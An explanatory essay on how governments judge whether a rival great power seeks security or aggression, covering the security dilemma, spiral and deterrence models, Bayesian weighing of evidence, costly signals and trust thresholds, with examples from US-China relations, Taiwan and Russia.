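# Judging whether a rival great power seeks security or aggression

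## Security-seeking, greedy and mixed states

Scholars of international relations usually explain why a rival arms and competes by the type of state it is. A *security-seeking* state would leave the status quo alone if it were sure of its safety. A *greedy* state wants to change the status quo for reasons other than safety, such as territory, status or ideology, and would want to even if nobody threatened it. A *mixed* state is both greedy and insecure. Many writers call security-seeking states "status quo powers" and greedy states "revisionist". In these terms, "state" is shorthand for the few people who decide its foreign policy.

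Greedy and insecure rivals call for different treatment. In the *Foreign Affairs* essay *Fear Factor*, the political scientist Charles Glaser (2024) wrote that the standard answer to a greedy rival is deterrence, which means building up military strength, making one's resolve plain, and applying economic and political pressure. For an insecure rival, he wrote, the solution is "not so simple". Weapons and alliances that would deter a greedy state give a frightened one more to fear, and it may respond by arming faster, seizing territory as a buffer or attacking first. Restraint is also risky, because a greedy rival will exploit it. A government therefore has to choose a policy while unsure which kind of rival it faces, and a policy that prevents war with one kind could help cause war with the other.

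American policy towards China depends on this judgment, though people seldom state it explicitly. Harvard Kennedy School (2026), announcing a talk on Glaser's latest book, framed the question as whether China is "mainly a revisionist or a status quo state". Officials in Beijing must answer the same question about the United States.

### The security dilemma

No authority above states can stop an attack or enforce a promise, a condition theorists call anarchy. Many of the things a state can do to protect itself also make other states less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) contrasts this with a person who fears burglars, who can put bars on the windows or move to a safer street without giving anyone but criminals reason to worry.

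The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma. In *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, Herz (1950) argued that groups living side by side with no higher authority over them worry about being attacked and dominated, so they are "driven to acquire more and more power" to escape the power of others. This makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst, and the cycle repeats. In Herz's account, this can happen even if every group wants only safety.

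The historian Herbert Butterfield reached a very similar idea at almost the same time, but located the problem in leaders' psychology. In *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, Booth and Wheeler (2008) interpret Herz as arguing that fear creates a structure of conflict between groups, and Butterfield as arguing that it comes from the inability of one set of leaders to enter into the "counter-fear" of another. Leaders know that their own motives are peaceful and cannot see how anyone could think otherwise. According to *'To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* (2008), Butterfield saw no prospect of leaders overcoming their mutual suspicion.

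Jervis used Rousseau's Stag Hunt to explain how states that all prefer mutual disarmament can still end up arming. Hunters will eat well if they all work together to trap a stag, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the rest get nothing. Each state's first choice is mutual disarmament, followed by being the only one armed, then an arms race with a high risk of war, and last, being the only one disarmed. A state will disarm only if it is confident enough that the others will too, and how confident it must be depends on the stakes. Let *a* be what a state gains from mutual restraint over arming alone, and *b* what it loses by disarming alone, compared with an arms race. Restraint is the better choice only if the chance that the other side also holds back is above *b*/(*a* + *b*). If *b* is nine times *a*, the state needs to be more than 90% confident that its rival will hold back. A state with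 no greedy aims could easily be less confident than that, and so arm.

Jervis asked why, despite the security dilemma, we are "not all dead", and answered that the dilemma varies in strength. States that are hard to destroy can safely wait to see what a rival does. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, an island with stable politics, could take disturbances on the Continent fairly calmly because it had time to stop an aggressor that had already shown itself. Austria, surrounded by strong powers, did not have that time, and claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' affairs.

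The political scientist Sebastian Rosato rejects this. In *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* (2026), he argues that great powers are always under the security dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. If Rosato is right, nearly every great power competes whatever its motives, so an observer can learn very little about a rival's motives from the fact that it competes. On Jervis and Glaser's view, some states are safe enough to hold back, so a safe state that arms anyway gives others a reason for suspicion.

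### Spirals and failed deterrence

Booth and Wheeler split a government's problem into two steps. It first has to interpret the rival's actions as either self-protection or preparation to change the status quo. It then has to respond with deterrence or with *reassurance*, which means trying to convince the rival that the government's own motives are security-seeking. In the mid-1930s the British government was unsure about the new Nazi regime. It could confront German rearmament and perhaps inflame German nationalism, or accept it and perhaps give Germany a head start in an arms race.

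*17.40F17 American Foreign Policy Lecture Slides* (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2017) explains Jervis's two models of how a state's response to a rival can go wrong. In the *spiral model*, a state threatens or punishes another to improve its behaviour, but the target becomes angry or frightened and acts more aggressively. The first state concludes that it was too mild and adds pressure, and two countries with only minor differences can end up at war. In the *deterrence model*, the mistake is a concession. The rival believes that it frightened the other side into giving way, so it demands more. When the other side finally stands firm, the rival doesn't believe its threats. Conciliation is safer than threats if the spiral model fits, but the reverse is true under the deterrence model.

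Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, linked the spiral model to the First World War and the deterrence model to the Second, while warning that the models only approximate those wars. He thought that people who argue for firmness and people who argue for conciliation mostly disagree about what a particular adversary wants, rather than about how states behave in general.

An arms buildup may frighten a rival that has no aggressive aims, which is the danger the spiral model describes. Richard Perle, who became an assistant secretary of defense, overlooked this danger when he said that the United States should build up its arms whenever it doubted Soviet intentions. He reasoned that if the Soviets were aggressive, the country would need the weapons, and if they weren't, it would only have wasted money. Jervis cited this as an example of leaders who assume that others can see their peaceful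 motives.

The MIT notes add that some aggressors don't know they are aggressors. A state that knows its claims are illegitimate will see a concession as weakness. With a state that sincerely believes in its claims, concessions may be safer and standing firm more dangerous. So a government has to judge how the rival sees itself, as well as what it wants.

Hostility can also spiral between states whose goals are incompatible, so a spiral does not prove that the spiral model applies. Tension between the United States and Japan rose through the 1930s and ended in the American oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor. Jervis thought the threats on each side largely revealed goals that were already incompatible, since Japan would rather risk defeat than give up dominance of China, and the United States would rather fight than let Japan succeed. He later took a similar view of the Cold War. In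 *Introduction*, an essay on Jervis's influence, Gavin recalls being stunned to realize that the scholar most closely associated with the security dilemma did not think it had caused the Cold War.

### Motive and intention

The word "aggressive" can describe either a state's motive or its intention, and one does not determine the other. A state's *motive* is its reason for acting, which may be fear, greed or both. Its *intention* is what it plans to do, now or in future. *Aggressive intent* is a plan or readiness to use force or coercion first, whatever the motive.

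| | No plan to attack | Plans to attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Security-seeking** | Feels safe enough, or thinks war more dangerous than waiting | Expects to be weaker later and would rather fight now, or wants a buffer against attack |
| **Greedy** | Wants change, but fears defeat or hopes to get its way without war | Wants change and thinks force will bring it at a bearable price |

People tend to forget that a state may attack out of fear. Suppose it thinks its rival will be much stronger in ten years. The rival may promise to behave well then, and may even mean it, but nobody can hold it to the promise. Fuerst (2010), in *On the Strategic Implications of Power Shifts*, notes that scholars widely regard this inability of rising states to commit themselves as a key reason for preventive war, in which a declining state attacks before the balance gets worse.

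Jervis cites Austria and Germany, which attacked in 1914 largely because they believed that events were moving against them, and Japan, which attacked Russia in 1904 although its army put the chance of winning at fifty-fifty and its navy expected to lose half its forces. None of these cases clearly shows fear alone. Historians still argue over whether Imperial Germany wanted security or domination. Japan in 1904 also saw a chance to increase its influence over its neighbours, and in 1941 its leaders equated giving up control of China with giving up national survival. But the expectation of decline contributed substantially to the decisions to attack, and it can lead a state to attack even if the state is not greedy.

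Fear can also lead a state to expand in ways that look greedy. A state that lacks raw materials may try to control the places that supply them, and Jervis partly attributes Japan's drive into China and Southeast Asia to this. A state that gains a buffer zone may then need another to protect it. The British statesman Arthur Balfour complained that every five years or so he found a new sphere that Britain had to guard to protect the gateways of India, and that the gateways kept getting further away from India.

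In a 2015 Belfer Center policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, Rosato concludes from such cases that a state's goals are a poor guide to its intentions, because a security seeker may plan to make itself safer either peacefully or by eliminating its rivals. That seems too strong. Even though motive does not settle what a state plans, it affects what would change the plan. Making a fearful state safer can remove its reason to attack, whereas making a greedy state safer may only make it easier for that state to attack.

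Rosato's distinction between current and future intentions poses a harder problem. Even a government that read its rival's present plans correctly could not know what they would be later. New leaders come to power, existing leaders change their minds, and shifts in power, technology or alliances give everyone reason to reconsider. Jervis made much the same point in 1978, arguing that leaders who sincerely support the status quo cannot bind themselves or their successors to it. A correct reading can therefore go out of date, which is a problem for a government choosing weapons and alliances that will last for decades. Rosato doubts that great powers can be confident even about current intentions, but Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) dispute this in *Correspondence*.

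### States that are both

Glaser argued in 2024 that many states are both greedy and insecure, and that the principal rivals of the United States probably are. Asking which of the two a rival is may therefore be the wrong question. A mixed state would stay dissatisfied even if it were certain that its adversary wanted only security, and insecurity makes it more aggressive still.

Glaser's main example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. One camp blames factors inside Russia, namely Vladimir Putin's beliefs about Ukrainian history and imperial nationalism, and regards the complaints about NATO as disingenuous. The other camp argues that NATO made Russia insecure by expanding eastward, promising in 2008 that Ukraine would eventually join, and building closer military ties with Ukraine. Glaser mentions a version of this view in which NATO was the greedy party, enlarging the West for reasons unrelated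 to its own security.

If Russia is a mixed state, both camps are partly right. On this reading, Moscow had designs on Ukraine well before NATO moved towards including it, and the prospect of NATO expansion made Moscow more willing to act on them. The West would then probably never have had a good option, because giving up expansion might have delayed the invasion without stopping it, and admitting Ukraine would have made Russia less secure. NATO held out membership without granting it, which may have frightened Russia without deterring it. This argument rests on contested evidence about what the Kremlin wanted and feared.

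A mixed rival is hard to handle and hard to read because it is both greedy and afraid. Containing its greed takes a strong deterrent, but the deterrent feeds its fear, which can make it harder to deter. Restraint alone looks too risky. Evidence of fear also does not rule out greed. A government might intercept private messages expressing real alarm about encirclement and still be facing a state that would expand if the alarm went away.

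A state can also be driven first by ambition and then by fear. An essay in The American Interest (2018) argued that some of the most dangerous moments between great powers have come when a revisionist power grew more ambitious as it rose, then began to decline prematurely. It urged American strategists to worry about how Russia and China would act as their relative power declined.

### Taiwan and the disputed status quo

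The definitions of all these types refer to the status quo, but states sometimes disagree about what it is. For the United States and China, the important disagreement is over Taiwan. Glaser thinks the two otherwise have little reason to fear each other, because the Pacific makes invading either homeland virtually impossible and both can deploy nuclear forces that would survive an attack.

China considers Taiwan part of its homeland, and its officials see preventing the island's formal independence, and possibly using force to achieve unification, as protecting their own territory. The United States takes no official position on Taiwan's final status, but it opposes settling the matter by force and maintains its ability to defend the island. Glaser concludes that this is not, strictly speaking, a security dilemma, because the two governments disagree about the political status quo and about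 acceptable ways to resolve the dispute.

The United States and China can each sincerely call their own conduct over Taiwan defensive. Beijing sees American support as helping part of China to break away, while Washington sees Chinese military preparations as a threat to overturn an existing arrangement by force. Even giving Taiwan purely defensive weapons doesn't ease tensions, because they could make Taiwan more willing to declare independence and would reduce China's ability to coerce it.

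The labels therefore depend on which status quo an analyst uses as the baseline. Analysts who call China greedy because it might use force over Taiwan, or the United States greedy for arming the island, have already chosen one. It seems best to state the baseline openly and to give more weight to conduct in places where the two governments agree on what the status quo is.

The policy choice is unpleasant whichever baseline one picks. In 2024 Glaser saw only bad options for Washington. Continuing to defend Taiwan would keep threatening China's sense of security, and stopping might invite an invasion. The MIT Security Studies Program's *Charles L. Glaser's New Book Retrench, Defend, Compete* (2025) describes his later case for ending the American security commitment to Taiwan.

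### From weapons to motives

Counting a rival's weapons is not enough to judge its motives, because the same forces can serve security or aggression. Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas "no naval victory could bring us any nearer to Berlin". The British took the German fleet to be purely offensive. Jervis calls the British position half correct. Germany did build its navy against Britain, but the British often overlooked that their own navy could seize German colonies and trade in any quarrel, whatever Britain intended.

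Something similar happened when the Obama administration shifted forces towards East Asia in response to China's growing conventional strength. Glaser writes that Chinese leaders thought the United States already had ample forces there for its stated purposes, so they saw the addition as hostile. Inferring motive from a count of ships always requires a judgment of how much is enough for safety, and rivals make that judgment differently. Separating offensive weapons from defensive ones helps only partly.

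Some policies depend less on judging the rival correctly. Ashford (2021), in *Assumption #1*, warns that assuming a rival is revisionist leaves only the most confrontational options. She recommends steps that would be useful even if the rival proved more revisionist than expected, such as more contact between governments and less reliance on forward-deployed American troops. Jervis also wanted policies that would not "fail disastrously" if the guess behind them was wrong, but admitted that neither officials nor academics had fully worked out how to design them.

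To infer a rival's motives, a government can compare two hypotheses, that the rival is security-seeking or that it is greedy, or three if it treats mixed states separately. The evidence it can use is what the rival's leaders say, how the rival trades, what nuclear forces it builds, and which agreements it signs and keeps. The government usually has to decide how far to deter and how far to reassure before the evidence is complete.

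## How to weigh a piece of evidence about intentions

To learn anything about a rival's motive from a piece of evidence, a government has to compare how probable that evidence would be if the rival were greedy and if it were frightened. A new missile base fits a suspicion of greed, but frightened states build missile bases too.

The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a piece of evidence favors one view of the rival over the other. It is the probability of the evidence if the rival is greedy, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the rival is security-seeking. A ratio above 1 should raise the estimate that the rival is greedy, and a ratio below 1 should lower it. If the ratio is 1, the estimate should not change, however alarming or encouraging the evidence looks.

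The observer updates by Bayes' rule, multiplying its earlier odds by the ratio. In an example with invented numbers, a government thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival is greedy (counting mixed states as greedy) and a 60% chance that it is security-seeking, so the odds of greed are 2 to 3.

The rival's leader gives a speech about peace. Almost all leaders give such speeches, so the government puts the chance of one at 90% if the rival is greedy and 95% if it seeks security. The ratio of the first chance to the second is about 0.95, so the estimated probability that the rival is greedy falls only from 40% to 38.7%.

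Suppose instead that the rival cuts its forces, and inspectors verify the cut. The government thinks a greedy state would do this 10% of the time and a security-seeking state 50% of the time. Out of 100 such rivals, 40 would be greedy, and 4 of those would cut their forces. The other 60 would be security-seeking, and 30 of those would cut theirs. So 4 of the 34 states that cut their forces, or 11.8%, are greedy.

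Even if inspectors see the same tanks leave service, the cut is much weaker evidence when a greedy state would expect to be stronger later. Such a state loses little by cutting now, because it did not plan to fight yet, and the cut may persuade its neighbours not to arm in the meantime. If that raises the chance that a greedy state would make the cut from 10% to 40%, the estimated probability that the rival is greedy falls only to 34.8%.

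| Evidence | Probability if greedy | Probability if security-seeking | Likelihood ratio | New estimate of greed (from 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful speech | 90% | 95% | 0.95 | 38.7% |
| Verified arms cut | 10% | 50% | 0.2 | 11.8% |
| Same cut, if a greedy state expects to be stronger later | 40% | 50% | 0.8 | 34.8% |
| No arms cut | 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 54.5% |

The last row is easy to forget. If a cut would have been reassuring, its absence has to be at least slightly worrying, and treating the absence as meaningless is an arithmetic error.

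All these percentages are judgments, since nobody can observe a hundred copies of the same rival. They are useful mainly because they make an analyst write down how a security-seeking state would probably behave in the rival's position, a question that people who are already suspicious tend not to ask. They also show what a disagreement is about. If two officials both start at 40% but one ends at 11.8% and the other at 34.8%, they disagree about whether a greedy state would fake the cut, and they can look for evidence on that. Two officials can also agree on every likelihood and end up far apart because they started from different estimates. One who began 80% sure that the rival was greedy would still put the chance at 44.4% after the more convincing cut.

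Repetition can make weak evidence look strong. Suppose three of the rival's officials make the same threatening statement in one week, and one such statement is twice as likely from a greedy state as from a security-seeking one. The first statement should raise the estimated probability that the rival is greedy from 40% to 57.1%. An analyst who treats all three as independent will double the odds three times and reach 84.2%. But if the officials were all repeating guidance from one office, the second and third statements would have followed the first whatever the rival's type. They add almost nothing, so the estimate should stay near 57%. An analyst can make the same mistake with three intelligence reports that rely on a single informant.

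### Signals, indices and costs

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Jervis distinguished between signals and indices. A *signal* is a statement or act whose meaning both sides understand by convention, such as a diplomatic note or the recall of an ambassador. A deceiver can send one as easily as an honest state can. An *index* is a statement or act that observers think is hard to fake, because they believe it is tied to what the state can or wants to do.

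The American air force general Carl Spaatz argued that whether the Soviet Union built shelters for its civilians could be among the most important indicators of its intentions. Shelters are expensive, so building them may reveal a good deal about whether a state takes war seriously. They may reveal much less about why, because shelters make war less terrible for a state whether it plans to attack or expects to be attacked. A rival that knows which indicator an observer is watching can also try to manipulate it.

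A costly signal is a deliberate message with some of the strength of an index. International relations scholars took the idea from economics, where Michael Spence had used it to explain how education could reveal a worker's ability even if it taught nothing useful. The political scientist James Fearon adapted it in 1997 and described two mechanisms. A state *sinks costs* when it gives up something at the outset that it will not get back whatever happens. It *ties its hands* when it does something that will harm it later only if it breaks its word.

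Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that these two mechanisms differ in when the state pays and in whether the payment depends on what it does afterwards. That leaves two combinations that Fearon had not named. *Instalment costs* fall due in the future whatever the state does. *Reducible costs* are paid now, but the state can offset them later by keeping its word. An American nuclear base in an allied country involves a sunk cost, the construction, and an instalment cost, the upkeep, which Quek estimated at about $260 million a year for a base in Europe. Bomb shelters are a reducible cost for a state that threatens war, because if it does fight, the lives saved offset part of the expense.

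Fearon and Quek mainly studied *resolve*, meaning a state's willingness to carry out a threat. To reassure a rival, a state instead needs to take steps that would hurt it if it attacked. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) adapts their work to reassurance in this way, as part of studying how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival.

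| Mechanism | When the state pays | Does the cost depend on what it does later? | Example of a threat | Example of a reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays if it breaks its word | A president publicly vows to defend an ally | A president publicly vows not to attack first |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Building a base in the ally's country | Paying to dismantle a missile factory |
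| Instalment cost | Later | No | Paying for the base's upkeep | Paying every year to host foreign inspectors |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, it recovers some of the cost if it keeps its word | Building bomb shelters | Leaving assets with a third party that returns them if the promise holds |

Real signals usually combine different kinds of cost. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy announced a blockade and evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo. Soviet military intelligence also reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties. Quek classes the evacuation and the hospital order as reducible costs because both would have reduced American losses in a war. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, received the hospital report just before he proposed a peaceful settlement. He also learned at about the same time that American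 forces had gone on a higher alert, so it is hard to say how much the hospital report influenced him.

Quek tested the four mechanisms separately on 1,707 American adults in 2017. Participants read that Country X was threatening war over a piece of territory and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated how likely X was to follow through. Sunk, instalment and tied-hands costs made the threat more believable than no cost only when they were large, while reducible costs did so even when they were small. The study measured belief in threats, so it is only indirect evidence about reassurance, to which people may react differently.

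A large sacrifice distinguishes a security-seeking state from a greedy one only if it is harder for one of them to bear. The central result of *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they will take more risk for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will. We can expect this difference because both types suffer if a rival exploits their restraint, but only a greedy state also gives up something it wanted, the chance to exploit the rival. A ceremony that costs a billion dollars is equally expensive for both, so it is weak evidence of motive unless one of them values being trusted more.

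A greedy state may value avoiding an attack more than a restrained state does. Patell and Guest consider a state that is about to become dominant and wants to stop others from attacking it first. Avoiding that attack spares either type of state a war, but it also gives a greedy state the chance to dominate everyone else. A greedy state will therefore bear any sunk or instalment cost that a restrained state would, and delay its aggression. Both types are about equally likely to bear the cost, so the likelihood ratio is close to one.

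Tying hands can still work in this situation, though it reveals nothing about motive. In Patell and Guest's model, if the penalty for breaking a promise is at least as large as the gain from dominance, both types make the promise and keep it, so the rival no longer needs to know which type it is facing. However, Patell and Guest think that AI could make the gains too large for ordinary penalties to outweigh. A leader's embarrassment at breaking a public promise would almost certainly not be enough.

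### The trust threshold

Even with a good estimate of a rival's intentions, a government still has to consider what it stands to lose. If it is 60% sure the rival is security-seeking, it might sensibly hold back in one situation and arm in another.

Kydd treats trust as a probability, namely how likely one side thinks it is that the other would rather return cooperation than exploit it. Call this probability *p*, the chance that the rival is security-seeking. The government's payoffs are:

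- *R* if both sides restrain themselves
- *T* if it competes alone while the rival holds back
- *P* if both compete
- *S* if it restrains itself alone

Suppose a security-seeking rival will hold back and a greedy one will compete. Restraint then gives the government *pR* + (1 − *p*)*S* on average, and competing gives it *pT* + (1 − *p*)*P*. Restraint is at least as good when

*p*(*R* − *T*) ≥ (1 − *p*)(*P* − *S*),

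which rearranges to

*p* ≥ (*P* − *S*) / ((*P* − *S*) + (*R* − *T*)).

The right-hand side, the *trust threshold*, is the condition *b*/(*a* + *b*) from Jervis's Stag Hunt, with *R* − *T* as *a* and *P* − *S* as *b*. The formula applies only if *R* is larger than *T*, meaning the government prefers mutual restraint to exploiting the other side. When both sides have these preferences, the game is a *trust dilemma*, in which each would choose mutual restraint but will compete if it expects the other to. For a greedy government, *T* is larger than *R*, and no amount of trust makes restraint the better choice.

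With *R* = 4, *T* = 3, *P* = 2 and *S* = 0, the threshold is 2/(2 + 1), or two thirds. The government in the earlier example starts with *p* at 60%, so it should compete. The peaceful speech raises *p* to only 61.3%, so it should still compete. The verified cut raises *p* to 88.2%, so it should hold back. If a greedy state would often fake the cut, *p* reaches only 65.2%, just below the threshold.

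The answer is sensitive to *S*. If the government would lose some influence by showing restraint alone, *S* might be 0, as above. If its forces would be left badly exposed, *S* might be −4, which raises the threshold to about 86%, and the 88.2% reached after the verified cut barely passes. At *S* = −6 the threshold is about 89%, so even the verified cut is not enough. Two governments can therefore judge a rival the same way and rightly choose different policies, as Britain and Austria could after the Napoleonic Wars.

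The derivation also assumed that a security-seeking rival will hold back, but such a rival may be frightened too. The chance that the rival holds back is *p* multiplied by the chance that a security-seeking rival trusts the government enough to take the risk, and this product has to pass the threshold. With *p* at 88.2% and a threshold of two thirds, the chance of that trust has to be at least 76%. So a government can be right to trust its rival and still have to compete because its rival doesn't trust it.

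A government that falls short of the threshold and chooses deterrence still needs the rival to believe some of its promises. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that a threat works only if the target believes that defiance will bring punishment and that compliance will not. A rival that expects punishment either way has no reason to comply.

### Whether great powers can know enough

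All of this is of little use if evidence about great powers is never good enough to move *p* very far. Rosato (2014) takes roughly this view in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, arguing that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour gives others a reliable basis for judging its intentions. On this view, as Rostoks (2017) describes it in *Identifying intentions*, observers can reduce their uncertainty only marginally.

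Rosato asks what a rival plans to do. Knowing its motive would not be enough to answer this, since even a security-seeking state may plan to attack. He developed the argument in a later book. In one chapter, *Against Optimism*, he considers how a state might try to learn a rival's plans. It might get first-hand information about them, infer them from the rival's declarations, interests or actions, combine many weak clues, or use what it knows of the rival's current plans to predict its future ones. He rejects all of these methods and concludes that it is almost impossible for great powers to trust each other.

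In principle, several weak clues can add up to strong evidence. Suppose five clues each have a likelihood ratio of 0.7, meaning each is 0.7 times as likely to come from a greedy state as from a security-seeking one. If they are independent, together they lower the estimated probability that the rival is greedy from 40% to about 10%. But a greedy state that wants to look peaceful will try to do so in its speeches, trade and treaties all at once, so its clues will not be independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a greedy rival is imitating a security-seeking state in every visible respect. Then the combined likelihood ratio can never fall below 0.5, and the estimate can never fall below 25%, however many reassuring clues there are. A single act that a greedy state could not imitate without wrecking its own plans would lower the estimate more than all of those clues together.

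So Rosato seems right that gathering more reassuring evidence has limits, but those limits may not be as tight as he thinks. With a floor of 25%, *p* could still rise to 75%, which is above a threshold of two thirds but below one of 86%.

Kydd and Glaser's reply concerns how confident a state must be more than it concerns the evidence. In their 2015 exchange with Rosato, Glaser and colleagues accept that a state cannot be certain of a rival's intentions but deny that it needs to be. Rostoks quotes their argument that a rational state should cooperate once its belief that the other side will reciprocate "exceeds a certain threshold", which can be well short of near certainty. A government that is 80% sure its rival will reciprocate is very uncertain by Rosato's standard, but if its threshold is two thirds, it should still cooperate because competing would be the worse choice.

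In the same exchange, Mark Haas and John Owen argued that states frequently make major errors about capabilities too, in response to the view that states should look at capabilities because intentions are so hard to judge. Before both world wars, for instance, the European powers misjudged whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. Since both kinds of estimate are uncertain, there's no obvious reason to ignore either.

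Rosato argues from history that trust was missing even where other scholars have found it. *Intentions in Great Power Politics* examines supposedly trusting pairs, including Germany and Russia under Bismarck, Britain and the United States from 1895 to 1906, and the two superpowers from 1985 to 1990, and finds that each side was acutely uncertain about the other and that they competed for security as a result. If so, leaders in these cases were not sure enough to stop competing. But they could still have learned enough to compete less, or to cooperate on some matters, as the threshold formula predicts when stakes differ from issue to issue. Historical evidence is needed to tell whether they did.

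Governments behave as though intentions can be judged. Rostoks interviewed ten senior Latvian decision-makers about Russia. They regarded Russia's military capabilities as crucial but also considered its illiberal politics, its government's ability to shape opinion at home, and its recent breaches of international norms and agreements. Latvia had kept its defence spending low after joining NATO in 2004 even though it worried about Russian power, so Russia's capabilities alone did not drive Latvian policy. Ten interviews in one small allied country are thin evidence about great powers, and they show that officials judge intentions but not whether those judgments are accurate.

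Rosato's case is strongest on future intentions. Suppose *p* is 88.2% after the verified cut, and that each year a security-seeking rival has a 3% chance of turning greedy, perhaps because a new leader takes over. If the government learns nothing new, *p* will fall to about 65% in ten years, below the threshold of two thirds. Patell and Guest call this the *type shift* problem and show formally that a signal that would be convincing if types were fixed may not be if types can change. They suggest that continuing diplomacy can help by providing newer evidence. It also seems to follow that a government can be more trusting in decisions it can reverse quickly than in ones that bind it for a generation.

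### The risk of convincing a rival

The observing state uses the likelihood ratio to judge what an arms cut shows about its rival's intentions. The state making the cut is also unsure of its rival's intentions, and if it wrongly assumes that the rival seeks security, it will have fewer weapons to face an aggressor.

Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that this is the main obstacle to reassurance by military means. A small cut is safe, but it is unconvincing because a greedy state could make it too. A cut large enough to convince will often leave the state exposed. In the terms used above, a bigger cut makes the likelihood ratio more favourable but lowers the sender's *S*. A government that was 60% sure that its rival sought security, and had a threshold of two thirds, was already unwilling to hold back. If the cut would lower its *S* to −4, it would need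 to be 86% sure before making the cut.

Montgomery argues that reassurance is no easier when defence has the advantage over attack, even though a state could then give up some weapons and still be safe. Greedy states also buy defensive weapons under these conditions, so observers can infer little about a state's motives from its defensive weapons. And because every state is so secure, a state has to make very large concessions before others believe it has given up the ability to attack. Montgomery thinks states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only when observers can tell offensive forces from defensive ones and neither attack nor defence has the advantage. He illustrates the argument with the Anglo-German naval race, Khrushchev's troop cuts, and Mikhail Gorbachev's arms policies.

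Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, call this the "Goldilocks problem" and describe how Kydd's later work tries to solve it. Kydd's answer is to start with a smaller issue than the main one. In his model, two states play the game twice, and the stakes in the first round are α times those in the second. If α is very low, greedy states will cooperate in the first round so they can exploit the other state's trust in the second. If α is very high, security-seeking states will be too afraid to cooperate at all. Kydd shows that there is always a range in between where security-seeking states cooperate and greedy ones do not, however little the two states trust each other at the start.

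We can work out the range for the payoffs Yoder and Haynes use. A security-seeking state gets 2 from mutual restraint, 1 from exploiting its rival, 0 from mutual competition and −1 if its rival exploits it, so its threshold in a single round is one half. For a greedy state, the first two payoffs are swapped. Let *t* be the initial chance that the other side is security-seeking, and suppose *t* is below one half.

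A greedy state that fakes restraint in the first round gives up α, whichever type of rival it faces. It gains a chance *t* of exploiting a trusting rival in the second round, which is worth 2. So it will not fake restraint if α is above 2*t*. A security-seeking state that shows restraint in the first round gains α with probability *t* and loses α with probability 1 − *t*, an average loss of α(1 − 2*t*). It also gains a chance *t* of mutual restraint in the second round, which is worth 2. So it will show restraint if α is at most 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

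If *t* is one third, the first round can matter anywhere from two thirds as much as the second to twice as much. If *t* is 10%, it has to matter between 20% and 25% as much. Kydd is right that some range always remains. But two governments that deeply distrust each other would have to pick an issue of almost exactly the right importance and agree on how important it was, and arms negotiators can't measure stakes that finely.

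Yoder and Haynes tested the model at Purdue University on 321 people, almost all undergraduates. In each game, the computer secretly gave each player the payoffs of one of the two types and told each only how likely the other player was to be security-seeking (a third, a half or two thirds). After the first round, the players guessed each other's type and said how confident they were. They played for small sums of real money, and the first round was worth between 0.2 and 2 times as much as the second.

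The results supported much of Kydd's logic. When the first round was worth least, fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves came from security-seeking players, so cooperation revealed little. When it was worth most, almost 85% came from them, but far fewer players risked cooperating. Pairs of security-seeking players were most likely to end up cooperating when the stakes were in between, as the model predicts.

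Security-seeking players still cooperated much less than the model predicts. Under the model, two such players should always cooperate in the second round in 14 of the experiment's 18 combinations of trust and stakes. Their actual rate of second-round cooperation peaked at just over 40% with all levels of trust pooled, and at 54% when initial trust was high. When initial trust was low, pairs with no real conflict of interest failed to cooperate 60 to 80% of the time, even at middling stakes. Security-seeking players also refused to cooperate in the first round 43.4% of the time when cooperating was the better choice, given how players actually behaved. With high trust and a first round worth 0.6 times as much as the second, refusing lowered their expected earnings from $0.91 to $0.65.

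The players who refused to cooperate were also worse at reading the evidence. After seeing the other side cooperate, they raised their trust by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.25 among players who had cooperated themselves. They guessed the other player's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for the cooperators. Yoder and Haynes conclude that worst-case thinking is a trait of some people, not a rational response to anarchy, which would make Rosato's pessimism a better description of how leaders behave than of how they should behave. Foreign policy officials have more experience than students and may do better. But they also have far more to lose than a dollar, and unlike the players, they aren't told the true odds that their rival is greedy.

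## Reading what leaders say

Most peaceful speeches are *cheap talk*, the theorists' term for statements that either type of state can make without losing anything. But governments make many statements, to different audiences and over decades, and they do lose something by making some of them. Analysts can study a government's statements to learn what it says it would fight over, whether its claims are growing and whom it fears. They disagree sharply about whether China's statements also reveal its motive.

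### A procedure for reading statements

An analyst should start with who is speaking and how much authority they have. In China, the most authoritative texts are the leader's speeches, party congress reports, government white papers and the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper. Lingua Sinica, a publication on Chinese media, describes the paper as a platform for political signalling, with language so formal and repetitive that it can be usefully analysed by counting words.

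It is harder to tell whether people close to power speak for the government. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. A few days earlier, Hu Xijin, a former editor of the *Global Times*, tweeted that China's military would be justified in using force to stop her plane from landing. Carla Freeman and Andrew Scobell, who studied the crisis through interviews on both sides, told Kuo (2025), in *China-US Policy Signaling and Perceptions*, that even their Chinese interviewees disagreed about whether the tweet was an authoritative signal, though the Pentagon took it seriously.

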